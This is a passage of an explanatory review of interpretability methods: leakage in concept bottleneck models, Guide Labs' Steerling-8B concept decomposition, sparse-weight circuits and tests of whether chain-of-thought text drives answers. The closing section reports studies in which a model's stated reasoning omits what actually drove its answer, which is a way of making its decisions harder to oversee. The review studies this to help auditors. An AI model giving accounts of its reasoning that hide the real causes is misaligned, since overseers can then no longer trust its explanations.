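The first two terms measure errors in the answer and in the concepts, as in joint training. In the third, *z_j* is the score for concept *j*, and *g*(*c_j*) is a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Two patients with fluid have the same target, so the third term penalizes any difference between their scores. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, which hides small differences.

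The squared distance limits how much information a score can leak. Almudévar and colleagues prove that *I*(*Z_j*;*X*|*C_j*), the information a score carries beyond its concept, is at most the average divergence between the score's distribution and the target's. With this noise, the divergence is half the squared distance. If the average squared distance were 0.01, one score could carry at most 0.005 nats, or about 0.007 bits, beyond its concept. A hundred such scores together could still carry up to about 0.7 bits.

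To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known factors off the concept list. They then estimated how much the scores reduced uncertainty about those factors, beyond what the true concepts did. The table compares an ordinary model with one that uses the strongest penalty they tried.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, Minimal | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
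| MPI3D (artificial objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (artificial objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Concept accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point. On the artificial objects, the penalty removed the leak completely, and the remaining accuracy was close to that of yes/no designs. The ordinary models had therefore been getting most of their answers from something other than the listed concepts. The penalty worked less well on photographs, and on CIFAR-10 almost all of the measured leakage remained.

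With a weaker penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage fell from 18.1% to 2.5%, but accuracy stayed at 100%, even though the concepts alone support only about 30%. The measure covered only the floor and wall colors missing from the concept list, but the scores could also carry the object's shape, which was the answer itself. So a model can get most of its accuracy from leakage even when measured leakage is small.

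Weaker penalties nevertheless worked best for interventions. With a low or medium penalty, Minimal models gained more from corrections than the yes/no designs did, especially when testers corrected only some concepts. Moreau and colleagues offer a variant that adds an estimate of concept-task leakage directly to the loss. They square the estimate, so the loss also increases if a score loses information that its concept should contain.

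### Why short lists make removal expensive

All three remedies try to make the answer depend on the listed concepts alone. If two bird species have the same value for every listed attribute, a model that succeeds in this cannot tell them apart, however clear the photograph is. A concept list is incomplete when

$$I(Y;X\mid C)>0$$

meaning that the image contains information about the answer that the true concepts do not. Removing leakage then removes useful information too.

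Developers often respond by adding a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that go from the image to the label predictor alongside the concept scores. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez added one to a yes/no model in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. A model with both concept scores and a side channel is called a hybrid.

The side channel restores accuracy but makes it harder to know what an answer depends on. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measure reliance on the side channel by replacing its values with ones that do not depend on the image and counting how many predictions stay the same. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even when the concepts were sufficient and the label predictor was flexible enough to use them.

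A simple label predictor can need a side channel even when the list of concepts is complete. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two concepts can express this, but the side channel can supply "first without second" and "second without first", and the predictor can add those two values.

Debot and Marra also penalise the difference between predictions with and without the side channel. They tried this on a model that classifies faces in photographs as young or not. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights were on unnamed numbers. With it, the large weights moved to concepts such as gray hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

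Side channels also complicate corrections, because they usually stay the same when a doctor changes a score. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) present a model that learns how the scores and the unnamed numbers vary together. After a correction, the model shifts the unnamed numbers to the values it predicts from the corrected scores. The researchers report that this keeps corrections effective and improves accuracy when the list is incomplete.

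### The case for benign leakage

In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because real concept lists are almost always incomplete. Labelling every image is expensive, and nobody can foresee every concept that a future task will need. Lists written by language models don't solve this, since concept-based models that use them still tend to be less accurate than black boxes. If users won't accept a large loss of accuracy, some information beyond the listed concepts has to reach the answer.

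Espinosa Zarlenga defines this kind of leakage as benign if it meets two conditions. What the model stores for concept *i* consists of $\bar C_i$, the part that an intervention overwrites, and *R_i*, the rest. *R* denotes all the *R_i* together.

- Sufficiency requires *R* to contain whatever the image shows about the answer beyond the true concepts:

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

- Localization requires the useful information about a concept to be in the part that the doctor overwrites:

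$$I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

Here $\hat C_{-i}$ is what the model stores for the other concepts, and $C_{-i}$ are their true labels. In the hospital's model, sufficiency would mean that the unnamed numbers include any sign of a fracture that the listed concepts miss. Localization would fail if those numbers also contained a second copy of the fluid finding, because the doctor's correction might then have no effect on the model's prediction.

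To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. It measures the error in the answer after every concept has been set to its true value:

$$L_{\text{int}}=E\big[L_y\big(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),\,y\big)\big]$$

Here *g* is the encoder and *f* the label predictor. After the correction, the predictor sees the true concepts *C* and the rest, *R*. The lowest loss that any predictor could reach is then

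$$H(Y\mid C,R)=H(Y\mid C)-I(Y;R\mid C)$$

The model cannot change the first term on the right, so it can lower the loss only by putting more useful information into *R*, as sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that the predictor is flexible enough and that corrections do not change *R*.

Localization has no such proof. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that neural networks tend to learn the simplest solution, and that reading a concept from the place where corrections arrive is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. In one experiment that supports this, a network trained with the new term, but with no loss for recognising concepts, still responded to corrections. The 22 internal values that testers had overwritten during training came to track their concepts, ranking about 81% of pairs correctly.

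### The test with 22 bird concepts

The main experiment used photographs of 200 bird species. The standard list of 112 yes/no concepts, in 28 groups such as wing color and size, completely determines the species. Espinosa Zarlenga kept seven randomly chosen groups, containing 22 concepts, and compared an independently trained model with minimal leakage to a hybrid that had 500 unnamed numbers and was trained with the new term.

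The hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds correctly and the non-leaky model 47.6%. They recognised the concepts almost equally well, ranking 93.7% and 93.9% of pairs correctly. The hybrid also responded well to corrections, whereas large hybrids trained without the term barely responded.

Espinosa Zarlenga then asked whether the two models used the concepts in the same way. Both had linear label predictors, so the weights for each species could be compared directly. On average, 4.31 of the five largest weights were on the same concepts in the hybrid and the non-leaky model. The overlap was 4.45 between two non-leaky models trained from different random starts, and only 2.01 between the non-leaky model and a hybrid trained without the term. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why people shouldn't call the hybrid interpretable if they call the non-leaky model interpretable.

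The results for corrections are convincing, and the same pattern appeared on four other tasks. They show that leakage does not always prevent useful interventions. The comparison of weights is much weaker evidence that the 22 concepts explain the hybrid's answers.

The concept scores do not explain the accuracy gap of about 26 percentage points. Some of it might have come from the non-leaky model's predictor, which learned from perfect labels and then had to work with imperfect scores. But after several corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than the non-leaky model was with all 22 concepts correct, so most of the gap probably comes from information outside the 22 concepts. At least 35% of the hybrid's correct answers (25.7 out of 73.3) were for birds that the non-leaky model got wrong, and for many of these the concepts may not explain the answer.

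A top-five list cannot rule this out. Suppose the five largest weights for a species are all 2 and belong to named concepts, while each of the 500 unnamed numbers has a weight of 0.1. If every input ranges from 0 to 1, the five concepts can move the score by at most 10, and the unnamed numbers can move it by 50. The top five would still match those of a non-leaky model. Unnamed numbers may also have a much wider range than concept scores, so even a small weight can have a large effect. Espinosa Zarlenga found similar overlaps for longer lists, but these also compare rankings and omit the combined effect of the smaller weights. Switching off the side channel, as Debot and Marra do, would measure that effect directly.

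Working interventions also don't show that an explanation is complete. Suppose a model's score is 2 × fluid + 3 × *r*, where *r* is an unnamed number that records whether staff used the portable X-ray machine. Correcting the fluid score from 0 to 1 adds exactly 2, as the doctor expects, and if fluid matters, the corrections will improve accuracy. The doctor would still not learn that the machine can matter more than the fluid. Debot and Marra make the general point that a model can respond well to corrections while much of the relevant information passes through its side channel.

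### Corrections that help only at the end

Even the evidence on interventions is limited, because the new term trains the model for the case where someone has corrected every concept, and doctors will usually correct only a few. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) examines what happens when only some concepts have been corrected.

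A correction can provably do arbitrarily large harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. Suppose the encoder always misses fluid in pictures from the portable machine, and an unnamed number identifies those pictures. The predictor learns which answer to give for "no fluid, portable machine". When a doctor corrects the fluid score, the predictor receives "fluid, portable machine", a combination that never occurred in training, so its output could be anything.

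Verghese and colleagues then trained hybrids on the bird photographs with 80 lists of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without the new term, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average loss. With it, correcting all 50 helped slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections. The harm was usually small. The percentage counts an order even if only one of its many intermediate steps was harmful, so it isn't the share of individual corrections that did harm.

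Their remedy is a second term that penalises any single correction that raises the loss:

$$L_{\text{mono}}=E\big[\max(0,\ \ell_{S\cup\{i\}}-\ell_S)\big]$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the loss after correcting the concepts in the set *S*, and *i* is the next concept to correct. Adding this term reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst harm by 92.6%, while species accuracy stayed at about 78%. Harm was more common when the concept list left out more of the relevant information, so corrections need the most testing in the models that most need a side channel.

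### Replies on partial explanations and shortcuts

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a leaky model's concepts explain its answers only partially, but argues that partial explanations are still useful and that experts give them too. When the list of concepts is incomplete, a non-leaky model explains its answers no more fully and is much less accurate, so there is little reason to prefer it.

This reply confuses two kinds of incompleteness. The 22 concepts don't fully describe what makes a bird a particular species, whichever model uses them. But if a model's label predictor receives only yes/no values for those concepts, they fully explain how it reached its answer, whereas they explain only part of how the hybrid reached its own.

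A second objection is that leakage lets a model use shortcuts, such as the type of X-ray machine, that fail at another hospital or disadvantage some patients. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this concern legitimate but replies that all neural networks can learn shortcuts and that researchers should study the problem separately. Shortcuts are indeed not unique to models with leakage, but many people choose a concept bottleneck to see what the model relies on, and a side channel lets the model use shortcuts that the concept list does not show.

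Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that claims about lost interpretability are unfalsifiable unless critics define interpretability. That demand is reasonable, and critics can meet it. For example, they could require the named concepts to account for at least 90% of each prediction. Testers can check this, and a hybrid could fail it while passing every test of its interventions.

### Choosing by use

If the concept list is short and doctors will mainly use the scores to correct mistakes, a hybrid trained with both extra terms is a good choice. The hospital should test it with the few corrections its doctors would make, in the order they would make them, and count the patients whose predictions get worse. If the list is nearly complete, a Minimal model with a weak penalty may work equally well without needing a side channel.

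An auditor looking for hidden reasons needs a stricter model. Independent training with yes/no scores is the safest of these designs, and its loss of accuracy indicates how much of the task the listed concepts leave out. The auditor still has to check how the encoder detects each concept, since a fluid score could depend on the type of machine even if it passes on only yes or no. If the hospital can't accept the lower accuracy, it should at least keep the extra information in a separate side channel, which a tester can switch off, unlike leakage inside a concept score. If the tester does this for 1,000 test images, the measured share of predictions that change will be within about four percentage points of the true share, with 95% confidence.

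A researcher who wants to learn how concepts relate to a disease should start by fitting a simple predictor to the true concept labels, rather than from either model's scores. This avoids the encoder and its leaks, although the predictor can still attribute a missing concept's effect to a listed concept that correlates with it. A hybrid can then help find the missing concepts. Marcou and colleagues describe an earlier method that searches the side channel for directions people can name. The researcher could label a sample of images for each candidate concept, add the concept to the list and see whether the gap in accuracy closes.

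## Finding how much of a language model's output its interpretable parts account for

Guide Labs has built a hybrid of this kind into Steerling-8B, a language model with named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Guide Labs sells this approach, and in June 2026 it introduced Clarity, a product that serves Steerling-8B to users. Most of the published figures about the model come from the company's own technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

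### A prediction as a sum

Steerling-8B scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and a higher score makes a token more likely. A transformer first turns the text into a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers for each position. An ordinary language model computes the scores directly from this list, but Steerling-8B first passes the list through a concept module, which splits it into three parts.

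- The known concepts are 33,732 named topics, tones and other attributes, such as "academic and commercial publishing". The module gives each one an activation between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by that concept's own list of 4,096 numbers.
- The 101,196 unknown concepts work in the same way but have no names. Training fits them to whatever the known concepts miss.
- The residual is what remains of the hidden state after the module subtracts both.

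In the final version, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts can be active at each position. The last layer is linear, so the score of a word *y* is exactly

$$\ell_y=K_y+U_y+\rho_y$$

where *K_y* is the total contribution of the known concepts, *U_y* that of the unknown concepts and ρ_y that of the residual.

Suppose the model has to continue the sentence "The patient was short of". All the numbers in this table are invented.

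| Part | Score of "breath" | Score of "money" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: lung disease (activation 0.9) | 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 | 0.9 × (−1.0) = −0.9 | 2.7 |
| Known: medical writing (activation 0.5) | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1 | 0.3 |
| All unknown concepts | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Residual | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

A lead of 5 makes "breath" about 148 times as likely as "money", since e⁵ ≈ 148.

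The three parts always add up to the original hidden state because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts miss. The sum would be exact even if the module chose its concepts at random, so its exactness is not evidence that the concepts matter. The predicted effect of an edit also depends on keeping the residual at its old value. If the software recalculated the residual after switching off "lung disease", the new residual would add the missing 1.8 back to the score of "breath".

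Guide Labs therefore has to push the model to use its concepts. During training, it randomly removes part of the residual, 10% at first and 30% later, so the model can't fully rely on it. A buyer still needs to know how much of the output the named concepts account for.

### How much runs through named concepts

Guide Labs measures this with what it calls concept contribution:

$$\frac{|K_y|+|U_y|}{|K_y|+|U_y|+|\rho_y|}$$

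For "breath" in the invented example, this measure is (2 + 5)/8, or 87.5%. But the known concepts contribute only 2 of the 8 points, or 25%, while the unknown concepts contribute 5. If those two contributions were swapped, the measure would still be 87.5%, but the explanation would be much more useful.

The table gives the measured values for Steerling-8B after each stage of training. Mid-training was a shorter run on text with more mathematics and code, and instruction tuning trained the model to answer requests.

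| Measure | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Residual's share | 14.9% | 12.4% | 10.7% |
| Match between labels and words, from 1 to 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Overlap between known and unknown concepts (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

The 89.3% combines known and unknown concepts, so on this evidence the known concepts could account for most of the output or very little of it.

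In an experiment on a smaller model, Guide Labs compared a compressed version of the unknown concepts with a full-sized one, using the same list of known concepts for both. Concept contribution was about 80% with the compressed version and 90% with the full-sized one. A developer could therefore raise concept contribution by about ten percentage points without making any more of the output readable.

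The formula also discards the sign of each contribution. If the known concepts added 6 to a score, the unknown ones subtracted 5 and the residual added 1, concept contribution would be 92%, but the residual would supply half of the final score of 2. The size of a word's score also matters less than its lead over other words' scores, because adding the same amount to every word's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the invented example, the known concepts supply 25% of the score of "breath" but 60% of its lead over "money".

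Switching parts of the model off is a more direct test, as with the side channels of image models. The release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the model's performance on those tasks does not depend mainly on the residual. But the test left the unknown concepts in place, so it does not show what the model could do with named concepts alone.

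Training without any residual reduced performance more. In models of about 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, levelled off at about 31% without a residual and 36% with one. Guessing would get 25%. Concept contribution was 100% in the model without a residual, but only because the hidden state had no other route to the output.

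The overlap between known and unknown concepts rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction tuning. Overlap makes the division of credit between them less meaningful, much as concurvity does in an additive model. Guide Labs argues that fixing the list of concepts in advance keeps explanations comparable between runs, but how much each concept contributes can still differ.

### Whether the labels fit

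Over a trillion tokens is too much text to label by hand, so Guide Labs automated the process. The language model Mistral Small read 44 million short passages and wrote about 500 million tags. Software grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. Mistral Small then named the remaining clusters, and Guide Labs merged near-duplicates to produce the final list of concepts. Guide Labs trained a smaller model to apply these concepts to the entire training text.

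A language model might give fluent names to meaningless clusters, so the company tested for this with people in two phases. The first phase covered 100 concepts from across the list. Nine people saw only the words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept, then named the concept themselves and rated how coherent the words were. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of the 303 responses and found them incoherent in 17%.

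In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the same words, without knowing where the names came from. They rated the machine-written names highest, at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants. Names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less, which shows that the raters could tell good names from bad ones.

This is a well-designed test, but its second phase covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the list. People confirmed that a name suited the passages that carried the label. They did not check whether the variable for that concept in the trained model, Steerling-8B, responds to the concept and nothing else. Guide Labs says the study validates its naming method and does not certify each concept.

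Two other measures do use the trained model. For the first, Mistral Small rated how well each concept's name matched the words whose scores the concept raises most, which gave the averages of about 3.8 in the table. Mistral Small also wrote the names, so it is not an independent judge. But in related tests of whether labels suited a passage, people gave ratings about 0.4 points higher than Mistral Small did, which suggests that its ratings were not too high.

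The second measure is how well the model detects known concepts in new text. Guide Labs reports an AUC of 96.2%, which means the model ranks a case where a concept is absent above one where it is present in only 3.8% of comparisons. Almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any one passage, so if the same rate holds within a passage, about 1,280 absent concepts would on average rank above one that is present. The labelling program presumably also supplied the correct answers for this test, and its labels averaged only 2.94 out of 5 for relevance on passages it had not trained on.

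None of these tests would detect leakage, such as gender information hidden in a "sports" variable. The overlap measure would also miss it unless an unknown concept encoded gender too. Detecting it would require repeating the leakage tests for image models on each of the language model's concepts.

### What happens with scale, and the cost

Guide Labs trained smaller models of several sizes to test whether interpretability improves with more computing power. All four of its measures improved: concept contribution, the match between labels and words, the overlap, and the accuracy of concept detection. Larger models mainly improved detection and reduced the overlap, while more training text mainly improved the match between labels and words. The company concludes that its models become easier to understand as they get larger.

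The trend holds within the range tested, but how far it continues is uncertain. Guide Labs fitted two curves to the concept contribution of models like Steerling-8B. One used only the total amount of computation and implied that the share would eventually approach 100%. The other treated model size and amount of text separately, and it explained much more of the variation between models but implied a ceiling of about 86%. For Steerling-8B, the first curve predicted 91.5% and the second 84.4%. The measured value, 87.6%, fell between them, so the residual may shrink further or may already be near its minimum.

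Steerling-8B is less accurate than most open models of its size, but those models had more training. Before instruction tuning, it averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six models from 2023 to 2025 that used 2 to 16 times as much computation averaged 57.8%. After instruction tuning, the gap was wider, at 33.6% against 45.4% for five models on a different set of tests. Guide Labs attributes the weak pretraining results partly to hiding too many words from the model and to a shortage of mathematics and code, so interpretability does not explain the whole gap.

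The best way to measure how much a concept module worsens prediction is to compare models that differ only in whether they have one. Guide Labs did this and found that prediction error fell at least as quickly with added computation when the module was present. That is evidence against the module worsening prediction more as models scale up. However, the concept list made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. As the company acknowledges, this probably made the smallest models unusually bad and the later improvement look steeper. The comparison also stopped at less than 1/200 of the computation used for Steerling-8B, so it does not measure the module's effect at that size.

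### What happens before the sum

The model computes the sum only after 32 transformer layers have run. Suppose the activation for "lung disease" is 0.9 because the text is laid out like a letter from a chest clinic. The explanation would correctly show that "lung disease" raised the score of "breath", but it would not show a doctor that the layout caused the activation. Guide Labs acknowledges this limit, writing "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable."

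The company offers a separate method for tracing a prediction back to the words in the prompt. It moves each word's internal representation in small steps from a "mask" symbol, which stands for a missing word, to the actual word, and adds up how strongly the output responds along the way. Starting from the mask makes more sense than starting from zeros because Steerling-8B learned to write by filling in masked words. But its training included only complete words and complete masks, not the blends in between, so the result is an estimate, unlike the sum over concepts.

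Guide Labs' steering experiments show that the earlier layers can be only loosely connected to the concept module. Steering adds a concept's list of numbers to the hidden state inside the transformer to make the model write about that concept. In the pretrained model, roughly a third of concepts never became active in the module, no matter how strongly Guide Labs steered toward them. An auditor could not have predicted this from the final sum alone.

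Guide Labs then added short phases of training the model to respond to such pushes. A language model scored the results from 0 to 2. The average score rose from 1.07 to 1.25 for expressing the concept and from 0.97 to 1.06 for text quality. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 for expression and 1.59 for quality with the pretrained model, so steering expressed the concepts more strongly but produced worse text.

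In an outside test, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) directly replaced the concept activations in Steerling-8B's module with chosen values and concluded, in the words of its title, that such methods "cannot correct language model errors". This is a reason not to assume that doctors could fix the model's mistakes as they can in some image models. But the test may not have been entirely fair, because the paper describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, whereas Guide Labs classifies only about 8% of them under medicine.

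### Making the whole computation sparse

Constraining every layer is one way to see what happens before the last step. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is non-zero, so each internal value affects many others. Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

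They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. One task, for example, is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it well, which they call a circuit. A circuit consists of nodes, which are individual internal values, and edges, which are the non-zero weights between them.

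The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention component uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Unlike Steerling-8B's list of concepts, this explanation traces the computation from input to output.

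On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance on the task, and deleting the circuit from the full model severely damaged that performance.

A small circuit can still be hard to understand. One circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. A simplified diagram of it has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the description have another 1,217. Each of the three circuits that the team studied closely took about a day of a researcher's work to interpret.

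Sparse models also add far more computation than a concept module does, needing 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they do not expect sparse models ever to match the best models. A later post on the work, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, refers to a "terrible cost" and treats the special training as a drawback accepted because it makes the circuits clean.

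### Whether the circuits describe the full model

Even in a sparse model, the circuit is a post-hoc explanation. The constraint guarantees that most weights are zero, but the circuit comes from a separate, later search for any small part of the network that can do the task. That part could do the task differently from the full model.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026) reproduced the main results and presented evidence that this happens. Gao and colleagues had already warned that their test was imperfect. They removed each node by freezing it at its average value, which can leave the remaining nodes working under conditions that never occur in the full model.

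Gao and colleagues' most convincing evidence is therefore a prediction they tested on the full model. The bracket circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. If the full model works the same way, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. When they tested the full model on very long lists, it made this error. Nobody would have guessed this weakness from the model's ordinary accuracy. The result supports this circuit, but not all the others.

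Another follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also counted the zero weights as trivially interpretable. In a model where 99.9% of weights are zero, that alone would make almost every parameter "interpretable", so only the figure for non-zero weights is informative.

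### Whether the findings apply to ordinary models

Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. This is some evidence that the dense models average brackets in the same way, but different mechanisms can fail on the same inputs.

Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models together with a dense one, using "bridges" that translate internal values between the sparse and dense models. In one test, they changed a sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results are promising, but two hand-picked examples in a four-layer model do not show that a sparse model can explain a large dense one.

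Other researchers look for small circuits in ordinary, dense models. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that single neurons describe such a model's computation as sparsely as the features found by sparse autoencoders, a popular post-hoc method. If this holds widely, researchers may be able to trace circuits without sparse training.

Such circuits would need the same scrutiny. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested another post-hoc method on a toy model whose true steps were known. The method could replace a chain of steps with a sum of single steps, which gave the right outputs but hid the intermediate reasoning. A reader who takes Steerling-8B's sum of concepts for the model's full reasoning would make a similar mistake, even though the sum is correct.

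### Figures to ask for

Someone who is offered a language model with readable parts should ask the developer for these figures.

1. The share of the output that comes from named concepts alone. This should include their share of the chosen word's lead over the runner-up, and the share in the worst tenth of predictions as well as the average.
2. The model's accuracy with everything unnamed switched off. Unless the model practised working this way in training, part of any drop will come from the unfamiliar conditions.
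3. The number of concepts a person has to read to cover most of that named share. If a screen shows the top five and the next 27 matter more in total, the screen is misleading.
4. The proportion of labels that people confirm by reading passages in which the finished model's variable is active, and others in which it is not. With 300 concepts chosen at random, the result would be within about six percentage points of the true figure, with 95% confidence.
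5. How well each sensitive attribute, such as gender, can be predicted from the values of concepts whose names don't mention it.
6. The accuracy of a model with the same size, data and computation but no constraint.
7. For a circuit, how often the complete model behaves as the circuit predicts on new inputs, especially inputs on which the circuit should fail.

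## Testing whether written reasoning drives the answer

Most language models have no concept module like Steerling-8B's, so people try to understand them by reading their chain of thought, the text they write before an answer, and often take it as an account of what the model computed. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that mention chain of thought. In 217 of them, the method or the safety argument depended on the text being a true account of the computation. The same was true of 14 out of 35 papers on medical AI.

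### How the text reaches the answer

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose each token, it runs the question and everything written so far through its hidden layers, which give every possible next token a probability. If *x* is the question, *c* the chain of thought and *y* the answer, then

$$c\sim p(c\mid x),\qquad y\sim p(y\mid x,c)$$

where ~ means that the model draws the text on the left from the probabilities on the right.

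Written reasoning helps because the model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out for a single token. Suppose the model has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. Once it has written that the third side is 13 cm, it can use the 13 in its next step.

The answer *y* depends on the question *x* as well as on the written reasoning *c*, and the hidden layers can use parts of the question, and carry out steps, that the text doesn't mention. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Lindsey and colleagues that examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the computation used a stored pattern for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model's explanation included only the method taught in schools, adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

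Suppose a hospital gives a model a patient's notes, which include the remark "Consultant thinks this patient can go home." The model writes about normal blood pressure and good oxygen, then answers "low risk". A doctor may want to know whether the answer depended on this text, which researchers often call "load-bearing" if it did, or whether the text states all the important reasons for the answer. Either can be true without the other. The remark may have led the model to write only about the reassuring readings, and that text then produced the answer but left out the remark's influence. Or the text may give all the important reasons, but the model would have reached the same answer for those reasons without writing anything.

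### Editing the reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's answers depended on its written reasoning by making four kinds of change to the reasoning and asking for the answer again. The model had 175 billion parameters and wrote about four sentences per question.

- Cutting it short: they kept only the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and counted how often the answer matched the original.
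- Inserting a mistake: another model rewrote one sentence with an error, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the altered sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.
- Paraphrasing: a model that could not see the question reworded the beginning, and the original model continued. If the original wording had contained a hidden code, accuracy should have fallen.
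- Replacing it with filler: they put rows of dots in place of the reasoning. The model still had extra tokens to compute with, but no words.

The table gives results for five of the eight tests. A dependence score of 0 means the change never affected the answer, and higher scores mean it affected the answer more often.

| Test | Dependence, cutting short | Dependence, mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
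|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic problems | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Completing a passage | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The written reasoning hardly ever affected the answer on easy school science questions. It often did on the logic problems, but it raised accuracy there by only about one point, so a gain in accuracy is a poor measure of whether the model uses its written reasoning.

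Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged, and filler dots did not improve it. For this model, the benefit probably came from the meaning of the written reasoning, not from a code hidden in the wording or from extra computing time. This does not hold for every model. Barez and colleagues cite later experiments in which meaningless filler helped models solve problems they had failed without it, particularly after special training.

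Lanham and colleagues also found that on seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after reasoning than the larger model did. A model that can find the answer immediately needs the written reasoning less.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar effect of difficulty within a single model. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, had answered correctly, altered one step and made the model continue from the error. The final answer became wrong in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The type of error mattered much less than the task. The school arithmetic test used only wrong numbers, and the same type of error led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on harder arithmetic.

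A model that answers correctly after a mistake is inserted into its reasoning may not have used that step, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, which means it did use the text. A model that has learned to check its own work could therefore do badly on this test because it reads its reasoning carefully. Jia and Mu asked another language model to separate the two cases. Depending on how they worded the instructions, it classified between 4% and 89% of the correct answers as cases where the step was not used.

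The answer may also depend on only part of the written reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for the point at which the text so far is enough to reproduce the final answer.

On competition mathematics problems, corrupting 20% of the numbers before this point left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the same corruption was applied after it. Averaging over the whole text would hide this difference.

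### What the edits can miss

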